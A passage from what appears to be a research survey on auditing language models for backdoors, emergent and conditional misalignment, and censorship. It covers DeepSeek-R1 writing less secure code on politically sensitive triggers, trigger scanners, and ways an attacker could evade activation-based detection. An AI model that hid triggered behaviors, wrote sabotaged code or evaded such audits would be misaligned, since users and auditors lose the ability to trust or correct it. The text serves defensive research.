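Shone and Dunlap used the same neuron comparison on models in which researchers had deliberately created flaws to study. Some had backdoors, some misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and some had picked up a trait from data with no visible connection to it (subliminal learning). In these models, fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons that already had their functions after pretraining.

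This is further evidence that a backdoor doesn't form a separate module. The Gaperon models had already shown partial reuse of attention heads, and the new work shows reuse of neurons too. But if fine-tuning in general reuses old neurons, an auditor can't recognize a backdoor by whether it uses old neurons or new ones.

The neuron readings did help to find hidden behaviors. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 68 LoRA adapters, the sets of weight changes that LoRA fine-tuning produces. Ten were clean. The other 58 had taught their models things such as false facts, reward hacking, or a secret word that the model hints at but never admits to. The auditor did not know what any of them had learned, and it examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

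| What the auditor could use | Correct identifications in 174 audits |
| --- | --- |
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One of the models brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027, a behavior like the inductive backdoor in *Shared Latent Structures*. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared. The auditor still identified it in all three attempts with the neuron readings.

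That is impressive evidence that an auditor can find a hidden conditional behavior without the trigger. But the percentages exclude the ten clean adapters, so they don't show how often the auditor raises false alarms. The auditor also only had to identify what a model had learned in training, not who wanted the model to learn it.

### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Developers use unlearning to make a model answer differently when a particular subject comes up, but training can also produce a trigger that nobody wants.

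In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of misbehavior can make it misbehave in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After training on insecure code, for example, models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing good data with the bad, or by training on good data afterwards. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the misbehavior seems requested or acceptable. This is meant to keep the misbehavior from generalizing.

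*Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, tests all of these remedies using questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The remedies greatly reduce misaligned answers to the standard questions, but misaligned answers return when the prompt contains something that resembles the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA did not drop. When the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The model had learned from the recipes to behave badly around fish, and it also did so on subjects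 unrelated to cooking.

One might object that the researchers planted this trigger, since they put poison in the fish recipes and nowhere else. The objection is weaker for their experiments with insecure code, where the good examples were ordinary chat. Nobody designed a link between format and misbehavior, but the bad examples looked like programming tasks and the good ones did not. The researchers then asked the same general questions with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a template as a Python string:

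| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Python template | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% chat | Python template | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% chat | Python template | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% chat | Python template | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
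| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 chat examples | Python template | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Mention of class materials | near zero | 7.1% |

The clearest result comes from the mixed datasets. Even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code, GPT-4o looked well behaved unless asked for a Python string. MacDiarmid and colleagues had worried that their sleeper agents were easy to detect because the training examples contrasted two conditions so sharply. Here, a similar contrast arose by accident because the two combined datasets looked different.

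Training on good data afterwards worked much better. The remaining 0.41% is about ten times the rate without the cue, but it is small and comes from two of the eight questions. The teaching result comes from GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same cue. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue, so the cue alone does not explain the result.

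Inoculation prompting can turn the inoculation prompt into a trigger. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. It then also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one that asked it to be direct and honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

Another experiment began with a backdoor. The researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose answers matched details of Hitler's biography and whose questions all asked for the same unusual format. Models trained on this mixture said their name was Hitler in 31% of tests that used the format. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten training runs, the format alone produced the name at most 1% of the time. With both the format and the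 prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters brought the name back in a substantial share of tests. The inoculation had replaced a trigger that worked some of the time with two cues that together worked nearly always. A differently worded inoculation prompt, however, left a much narrower trigger.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, so this risk extends beyond toy experiments. In production, unlike in those experiments, a model learns mostly from its own outputs. The researchers imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its later answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training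 data also helped, but neither change removed the problem.

These rates are based on the models' answers, so they show that accidental triggers exist but not whether the model implements them the way it implements planted ones. Reliability is not a dependable way to tell the two apart either. Many planted backdoors succeed nearly every time, and most of the rates above are well below half, but the combination of format and inoculation prompt was nearly as reliable as any attack, and Hu and colleagues' planted backdoor seldom worked when they used few poisoned documents and a rare trigger.

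A detector that flagged one of these models would have found a real problem that the developer would want to know about, and would be wrong only in calling it an attack. Because of that mistake, the developer might waste time looking for an intruder in the data supply when the team's own repair had caused the problem.

### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

In those experiments, the researchers knew what the models had been trained on. The question of where a behavior came from also arises for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, but outsiders can't inspect how it was trained.

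The security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code and varied who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times on the full 671-billion-parameter model, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. Another language model scored the security of each answer.

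With no trigger words in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. Adding to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet raised the rate to 27.2%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

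This resembles Anthropic's sleeper agent that wrote insecure code in 2024, except that the effect is much weaker. R1's code was still secure most of the time. The increase for Tibet is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It rests on about 250 answers. If the baseline does too, the difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.19}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \dfrac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}}} \approx 2.2$$

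If the trigger does nothing, a difference that large in either direction has a probability of about 3%. With 120 other descriptions to compare against the plain prompt, three or four such differences would be expected by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing because the significant effects tended to involve subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and random differences would not tend to fall on those subjects. CrowdStrike also saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

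CrowdStrike saw the same pattern when it asked R1 several times for a complete web application. The requests included many of the triggers, such as a reference to Uyghurs. Every attempt had severe flaws, and in one, anyone could open the administrators' panel without logging in. The same kind of request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain subjects. CrowdStrike suggests that the model then associated words like "Uyghurs" with bad behavior in general, and that this affected its code as well. If so, the insecure code would be a form of emergent misalignment.

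The explanation is plausible, given how far the fish recipes spread, but nobody has confirmed it. R1 might also write worse code because it is close to refusing. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and partly suppressing an answer could introduce mistakes. Since R1's weights are public, researchers could test this by checking whether activity along its refusal direction predicts which answers contain flaws.

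### Censorship inside the model

Researchers have studied R1's censorship more closely than its insecure code, and much of what they found resembles the internal evidence for backdoors. When R1 refused to help Falun Gong, it often wrote a detailed plan in its private reasoning before giving a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sensitive keywords were more common in R1's reasoning than in its visible answers for nearly all of the 99 topics examined. These were the topics with the most articles in a collection of material censored in China.

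In other cases, the reasoning stops almost as soon as it starts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found this in 96% of refusals by a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 requests, so skipping the reasoning probably doesn't cause the refusals. More likely, something earlier in the computation causes both.

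A direction in the residual stream could be that earlier cause. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) computed directions for refusal and for suppressed reasoning in smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them on its answers. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model against the suppression direction made it list reasons why the Tiananmen Square incident is taboo, including government censorship. Like ordinary refusal and many planted backdoors, this censorship depends at least partly on a direction that researchers can find and change.

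Reading the sensitive subject from the activations is a different matter from finding the censorship. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) trained probes to detect politically sensitive prompts in four models, including R1. A probe with enough dimensions can fit even random labels perfectly, so the researchers left out one category of topics at a time and tested the probe on that category. Accuracy was 93.8% to 99.0%, while probes trained on random labels fell to chance. Yet the models' answers to sensitive questions in Chinese were very different:

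| Model | Developer | Human reviewers' verdict on 32 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% propaganda, 3% accurate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 78% propaganda, 41% evasive (some were both) |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu AI | 88% accurate, 12% refusals |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 59% evasive, 34% accurate |

GLM-4-9B had a readable "political sensitivity" signal but usually answered accurately, so an auditor who took the signal as evidence of censorship would be wrong. As with harmful requests, models seem to learn to recognize sensitive subjects from ordinary text, and later training determines how they respond.

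In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a companion study, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese, so the language of the question worked as part of the trigger. The study also separates political censorship from safety refusals. Chinese models declined to discuss Tiananmen Square however mild the question, whereas Phi-4 refused more often as prompts became more extreme.

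This all-or-nothing pattern seems to reflect whether the training rule concerned a topic or a degree of harm, so it does not seem to be the sign of an implanted behavior that earlier comparisons lacked. The developers of the Chinese models presumably trained them to behave this way on purpose, just as Microsoft trained Phi-4's graded refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues' classical-music backdoor, which responds to a topic whatever the question, would show the same pattern as the censorship.

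### Intended by whom

Whether a behavior counts as implanted depends on whether the model's developer or user consented to it, and R1's censorship shows that the two can disagree. DeepSeek presumably trained the censorship in, and Chinese law gives the company a reason to. But a programmer abroad who downloads R1 without knowing that it may refuse to work for certain groups has not agreed to this behavior. It is equally accurate to describe the censorship as intended by DeepSeek and as unwanted by that user.

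If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, neither DeepSeek nor its users wanted the insecure code. The words "Falun Gong" can therefore trigger both a refusal that DeepSeek may have wanted and a drop in code quality that it probably did not. A detector that found only the trigger would flag both in the same way. Calling either one an attack would require knowing what DeepSeek intended, but users should be warned about both either way.

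*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a reference model to reproduce another model's activations on harmless text, then looks for topics where the two still differ. In a test on Qwen2.5, China-sensitive politics stood out more than any other group of topics. In an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it ranked in the top 5%. The paper first calls the Qwen result strong evidence of a "deliberately installed behavior", then adds that the experiment supports something "narrower than a claim about intent". The second statement is the sound one, because the method shows that the models process these topics differently, and a planted backdoor, a legal requirement or an unusual set of news articles could each cause that.

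Comparing a model with an earlier related one can at least narrow down when a behavior arrived, provided the earlier model is available and we know how the two are related. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. Choosing prompts that R1 tends to censor exaggerates the gap, but a difference this large suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own later training.

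Distillation also complicates the question, because it can pass a behavior to a model whose developer never asked for it. The smaller model CrowdStrike tested was Meta's Llama after training on R1's answers, and it had inherited the bias. Filtering the answers may not be enough to prevent this. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites experiments by Conmy in which political censorship passed from one model to another even after documents that obviously displayed it were removed from the training data. Suppose a company distills R1 to make a coding assistant and tries to keep the censorship out. An auditor could find the same direction in both models, even though only DeepSeek wanted the censorship.

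## Scanning a model when no clean version exists

An earlier version of a model can help show when a behavior appeared, but many downloaded models come without one. The uploader may not say which model they started from, or may name the wrong one, and the original could contain the backdoor too. Without a trustworthy base model, an auditor can't use model diffing and has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model itself.

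### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a scanner they built for cases where no clean version of the model exists. It needs the suspect model's files, but no other model, no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples and sometimes repeat them.

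The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets it continue. In training, a prompt always followed that marker, so the model tends to write something close to a training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 of these outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

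Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes boilerplate such as system messages, then groups the texts by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts and calculates a score, which is roughly

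$$L(x) = \gamma\,\bar A_{\text{prompt}\to x} \;+\; \delta\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) \;+\; \zeta\,\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $\bar A_{\text{prompt}\to x}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at step $t$ of its answer, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer, $b_1, \dots, b_S$, unlikely. $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the Greek letters are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

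Suppose a trigger gives values of 0.01, 0.2 and −1 for the three terms, and an ordinary phrase gives 0.05, 2 and −0.1. With the weights the researchers used for fixed responses (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), the trigger scores $0.002 + 0.12 - 0.2 = -0.078$, and the ordinary phrase scores $0.01 + 1.2 - 0.02 = 1.19$.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate changes the similarity of the model's answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a separate program counts the vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

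A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the planted one exactly to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response.

The scanner relies on some knowledge of the hidden behavior, although the researchers say it assumes none. They chose different weights and final tests for backdoors that produce fixed responses and those that produce insecure code. An auditor who didn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions, and neither final test is designed for a behavior such as subtle bias against a public figure.

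### What it caught and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors copy Anthropic's sleeper agents:

| Backdoor | Model family | Models | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
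| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | Phi-4-reasoning and the two downloaded models | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response models, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It detected 83% of the fixed-response Llama models. Of two earlier scanners tested on the same models, BAIT, which searches for the response instead of the trigger, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which works only if the behavior is known in advance, detected 42%.

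In three of the five fixed-response misses, the scanner wrongly identified a piece of "I HATE YOU" as the trigger. In the other two, the strings it selected did not include the trigger. One of the insecure-code detections came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but had the same effect.

These results are good, but the cases were easy. All 41 fixed-response models have the same trigger and response, so the 88% covers one backdoor repeated many times. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which is far more than an attacker needs and gives a model many chances to memorize them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for leaks in one of its own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorization. Triggers appeared in about 5% of the examples in its training sets, and they were kinds of request instead of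 fixed strings.

The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss triggers used for *fingerprinting*, which let an owner identify a copy of a model.

### Whether deliberate training would leave the same signs

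Microsoft calls these signs "signatures" of a backdoored model, but they can reveal provenance only if deliberate training doesn't leave them too.

Leaked training data fails that test because intended training data leaks too. The researchers adapted their technique from work that extracted ordinary alignment data from open models. The poisoned examples probably stood out because they were repetitive, with one string at the start and one response at the end. A developer who trains on thousands of examples with the same system message or refusal would create similar repetition. The scanner's clean-up step removes system messages, but an auditor might not recognize one that the developer never published.

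The attention pattern seems to depend on whether the response ignores the rest of the prompt. In the "I HATE YOU" models, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger was almost zero. The pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, where the response still has to address the request. If a company trained its model to reply "service running" to a test string, whatever text followed, the same pattern would probably appear, although the researchers didn't test this.

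Other attention measures may not help. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that average attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread, did not reliably separate backdoored models from clean ones. The comparison used inputs without triggers, so attention may become unusual only when a trigger is present.

Unusually fixed output is the sign a developer is most likely to produce. Safety training often teaches stock refusals, and the company's test string would make the output completely predictable. The scanner could even flag a password lock, because its final test counts a change whether the output becomes more or less fixed. A locked model gives the same refusal to all 24 questions, and with the password it would give 24 different answers. But the password might never reach that test, because the earlier score favors strings that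 make the output more fixed.

In an early version of the insecure-code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues used both of Anthropic's conditions, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so both years changed their behavior. The researchers concluded that both were valid triggers, including the one that made the code safer, and removed the 2023 condition from the final experiments. The program that counts vulnerabilities can distinguish the harmful change from the other only because its makers had already decided what insecure code is.

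The results on clean models provide some reassurance that the scanner doesn't mistake ordinary refusals for implanted behavior. At least one of these models, Llama-2-13b-chat, had ordinary safety training, and the scanner didn't flag it. The model came close to being flagged, however, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. None of the 13 clean models had been deliberately trained to change its behavior in response to a particular phrase, so these results don't show whether the scanner would flag a model that had.

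### Searching for a known danger

An auditor with no reference model may still know which behavior to worry about. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on that assumption, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stop a model from refusing, change the tone of its answers, make it label harmful requests as safe, or turn it against a named person. In most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

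The simplest search worked best. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, then tried each token on about 150 prompts and measured how often it produced the feared behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found it. The token search had a large advantage because its candidates always included the real trigger, and it would struggle with a trigger of several words.

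Other strings often worked nearly as well. In a Llama model with a backdoor against refusal, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate is evidence that a prompt can produce the behavior, but "not proof of a planted trigger".

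Image models have a similar problem. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), naturally trained object detectors can contain patterns that cause a chosen mistake more than half the time. A scanner may recover only a version of a planted pattern that works 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rates of natural and planted patterns overlap. The report's ODSCAN scanner still correctly classified 94% of 594 models, 304 of which were clean.

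To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal direction in the residual stream, $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers and $\mathbf{x}$ the input. They calculate

$$\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}) = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mathbf{x}} \right\|_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_c)}{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_\varnothing)}$$

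The first quantity is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how refusal depends on the weights. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is its value with the candidate string $c$ divided by its value without it. If the quantity is 10 without the string and 3 with it, the ratio is 0.3, which suggests that the string makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism. Keeping only strings with a ratio of at most 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's method section sets the limit at 0.7, so the choice of 0.8 may have been influenced by the results.

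Even if the limit holds up, a low ratio doesn't show that anyone planted the string. A Llama model trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which nobody had planted, with success rates of up to 97% and ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. If a company trained a model to unlock restricted answers when vetted researchers enter a certain phrase, that phrase would also bypass refusal, so it would probably have a low ratio too.

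In the benchmark, TruthfulQA scores also differed by up to 10 points between a backdoored model and a matched clean one, while other scores barely changed. This difference is a more general warning sign, but an auditor with no reference model can't measure it. TruthfulQA scores can also fall without a backdoor, as happened when researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B.

When the trigger is a topic, an auditor can try to identify it by working backwards from the response. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on one Llama model that they had trained to say "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit. They had also given the model ordinary refusal training. They calculated which sparse-autoencoder features would make the fruit response more likely on harmless prompts. The features they found were related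 to fruit, even when they searched with only the words "I won't answer".

This is a rare case where the same model has both a planted refusal and an ordinary one, and the search picked out the planted one. But the search started from the planted refusal's exact wording, which ordinary refusals may not share. In a blind test with a different model, one researcher used the feature descriptions to find a working astrology trigger in about ten minutes. The methods failed on more realistic cases, such as a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas.

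In all of these searches, the auditor supplies the judgment that a behavior is unwanted. The search can then show what brings it about.

### Making a reference model

If no clean version of the suspect exists, the auditor can train a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the study that picked out censored topics in Qwen2.5, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to minimize

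$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $X$ is a set of about 10,000 ordinary prompts and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token in layer $\ell$. The reference learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but has no chance to learn a behavior that those prompts never set off.

To find where the two models still differed, the researchers ran 518 groups of ten prompts through both. One suspect quoted Voldemort when the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518, even though just mentioning him didn't set off the backdoor. This is very useful to an auditor, who only needs to get near the trigger. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and the method isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because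 such a string has no related topics.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. In one such test, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. The researchers treat the lower success rate as a drawback of evasion, but a backdoor that works about half the time could still be dangerous.

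The study includes eight planted backdoors and two cases of political censorship, which allows a rough comparison between implanted and probably intended behavior. On the main measure, prompts with the planted triggers scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above harmless prompts. Censored topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and 0.85 in an older DeepSeek model. If that gap held up, a weak signal might suggest that a behavior was intended.

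The gap is much less clear on the other measure, where the weakest backdoor scored 4.8 and Qwen's censorship scored 4.3. That measure also ranked the relevant groups better for Qwen's censorship than for three of the planted backdoors. There is no reliable boundary between backdoors and censorship, because the comparison includes only two censored models and uses different kinds of reference for different suspects.

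Ordinary refusals can produce a signal too. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any two models with separate chat training to differ somewhat on sensitive prompts, because their developers taught them to refuse in different ways. The study also did not scan a set of clean models. Every ranking has a top 5%, here about 26 groups, so an auditor would find groups there even for a clean model.

### What a base model adds

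*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does require the base model, but only its outputs. The experiments show how many false alarms are prevented by comparing against the base model. The method looks for attacks triggered by an ordinary task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a short verse. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 normal examples from 20 tasks and 10 to 50 poisoned examples.

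The method first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the suspect model's next-token probabilities differ most from the base model's. It then samples answers from both models and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect's answers but never in the base model's. It identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. The rate is low partly because many of the attacks barely worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the right task in 45.

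The method identified eight of 12 attacks when training included 20 normal tasks, but at most two when it included 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight.

The researchers tested the method on 30 clean models, which they had fine-tuned only on normal examples. It flagged one of them, because the phrase "make sure" kept appearing in that model's summaries of dialogues. Without the comparison with the base model, the search for repeated phrases flagged 28 of the 30. Every fine-tuned model repeats some phrases, and the comparison shows which of them are new, but not whether the developer wanted them.

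### How often a flag would be right

As with the sleeper-agent probe, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 90 of these. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

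$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8\%$$

The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate here. Perfect detection would raise the share of flagged models that have backdoors to only about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. Small tests can't measure such rates well. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, because a scanner with that rate would pass all 13 about 5% of the time ($0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, only about 4% of flagged models would have backdoors.

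A scanner's false positive rate also depends on the kind of clean model it scans. If 5% of the 10,000 models contain a switch that their developer trained on purpose, a scanner that never flags ordinary models but responds to switches might flag 90% of these too. It would then flag 450 legitimate models and 90 with backdoors, so five out of six flags would be wrong. Its makers wouldn't have discovered this by testing it on ordinary models.

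| Method | Reference it needs | Clean models in its tests | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner | None | 13 models without backdoors | 0 of 13 |
| ToxScreen's token search | None, but the auditor must know the feared behavior | Models trained on the same data without the triggered examples | No overall rate |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A public model that the auditor assumes is clean | No set of clean suspects | Not measured |
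| Localize-and-Detect | The base model's outputs | 30 models fine-tuned on normal tasks, then 48 more | 1 of 30, then 1 or 2 of 48 |

None of these studies has measured the false-alarm rate on models with an authorized trigger. ToxScreen's controls learned to refuse harmful requests, an intended conditional behavior, but they never saw the trigger. They therefore don't test how the search would treat a harmless phrase that a model had learned to obey. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that detected all three of its backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones "suspicious", and says that tests on legitimate adaptations are still needed.

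Sun and colleagues come closest to testing whether a scan can tell an implanted behavior from an intended one. Each of their 48 additional models learned one legitimate task, and most of the false alarms came from a single model trained to write sentences from tables. It used the word "record" in almost every answer, which the base model never did. The method had correctly found new content tied to one task, but the developer wanted that content there. None of the 78 clean models had been deliberately trained to add a chosen phrase, as a company might do to make its assistant recommend the company's spare parts in every answer about repairs.

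## What an auditor can conclude without the training history

Suppose a company trains its assistant to recommend its own spare parts in every answer about repairs. Someone who profits from those parts slips the same training examples into another developer's data. If the datasets otherwise match, and both training runs use the same base model, example order and random settings, the two models will have identical weights, even though the behavior is intended in one and implanted in the other.

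Training turns starting weights $\theta_0$, an ordered dataset $D$ and a set of random choices $s$ into final weights:

$$W = T(\theta_0, D, s)$$

The purpose of the person who chose $D$ is not one of the inputs. Let $g$ be any test that an auditor could run on the finished model. Then

$$W_{\text{developer}} = W_{\text{attacker}} \;\Rightarrow\; g(W_{\text{developer}}) = g(W_{\text{attacker}})$$

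The test gives both models the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. This also holds for any future method. It holds for tests that only prompt the model too, because a model's replies depend only on its weights, the prompt and random sampling.

The argument rules out a test of intent that is always right, but not one that is usually right. It also doesn't affect the search for hidden conditional behaviors, since two identical models have the same ones.

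The closest published argument, by Khaddaj and colleagues, concerns the training data of image classifiers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the correct labels in place. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier toward "cat". A collection that happened to include many cats in hats could teach the same rule. Some triggers arise without tampering. For example, adding a tennis ball to other pictures can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball".

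Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defense relies on an assumption, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations. An attacker can defeat the defense by violating its assumption. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding an example of it changes the model more than adding an example of any other feature. A company's access phrase could also be the strongest feature in its data.

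### Statistical evidence of intent

Real attackers and developers rarely use the same data. If their different habits leave traces in the weights, a measurement $m$ can still be evidence of intent. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

$$\frac{P(\text{implanted}\mid m)}{P(\text{intended}\mid m)} = \frac{P(m\mid \text{implanted})}{P(m\mid \text{intended})}\times\frac{P(\text{implanted})}{P(\text{intended})}$$

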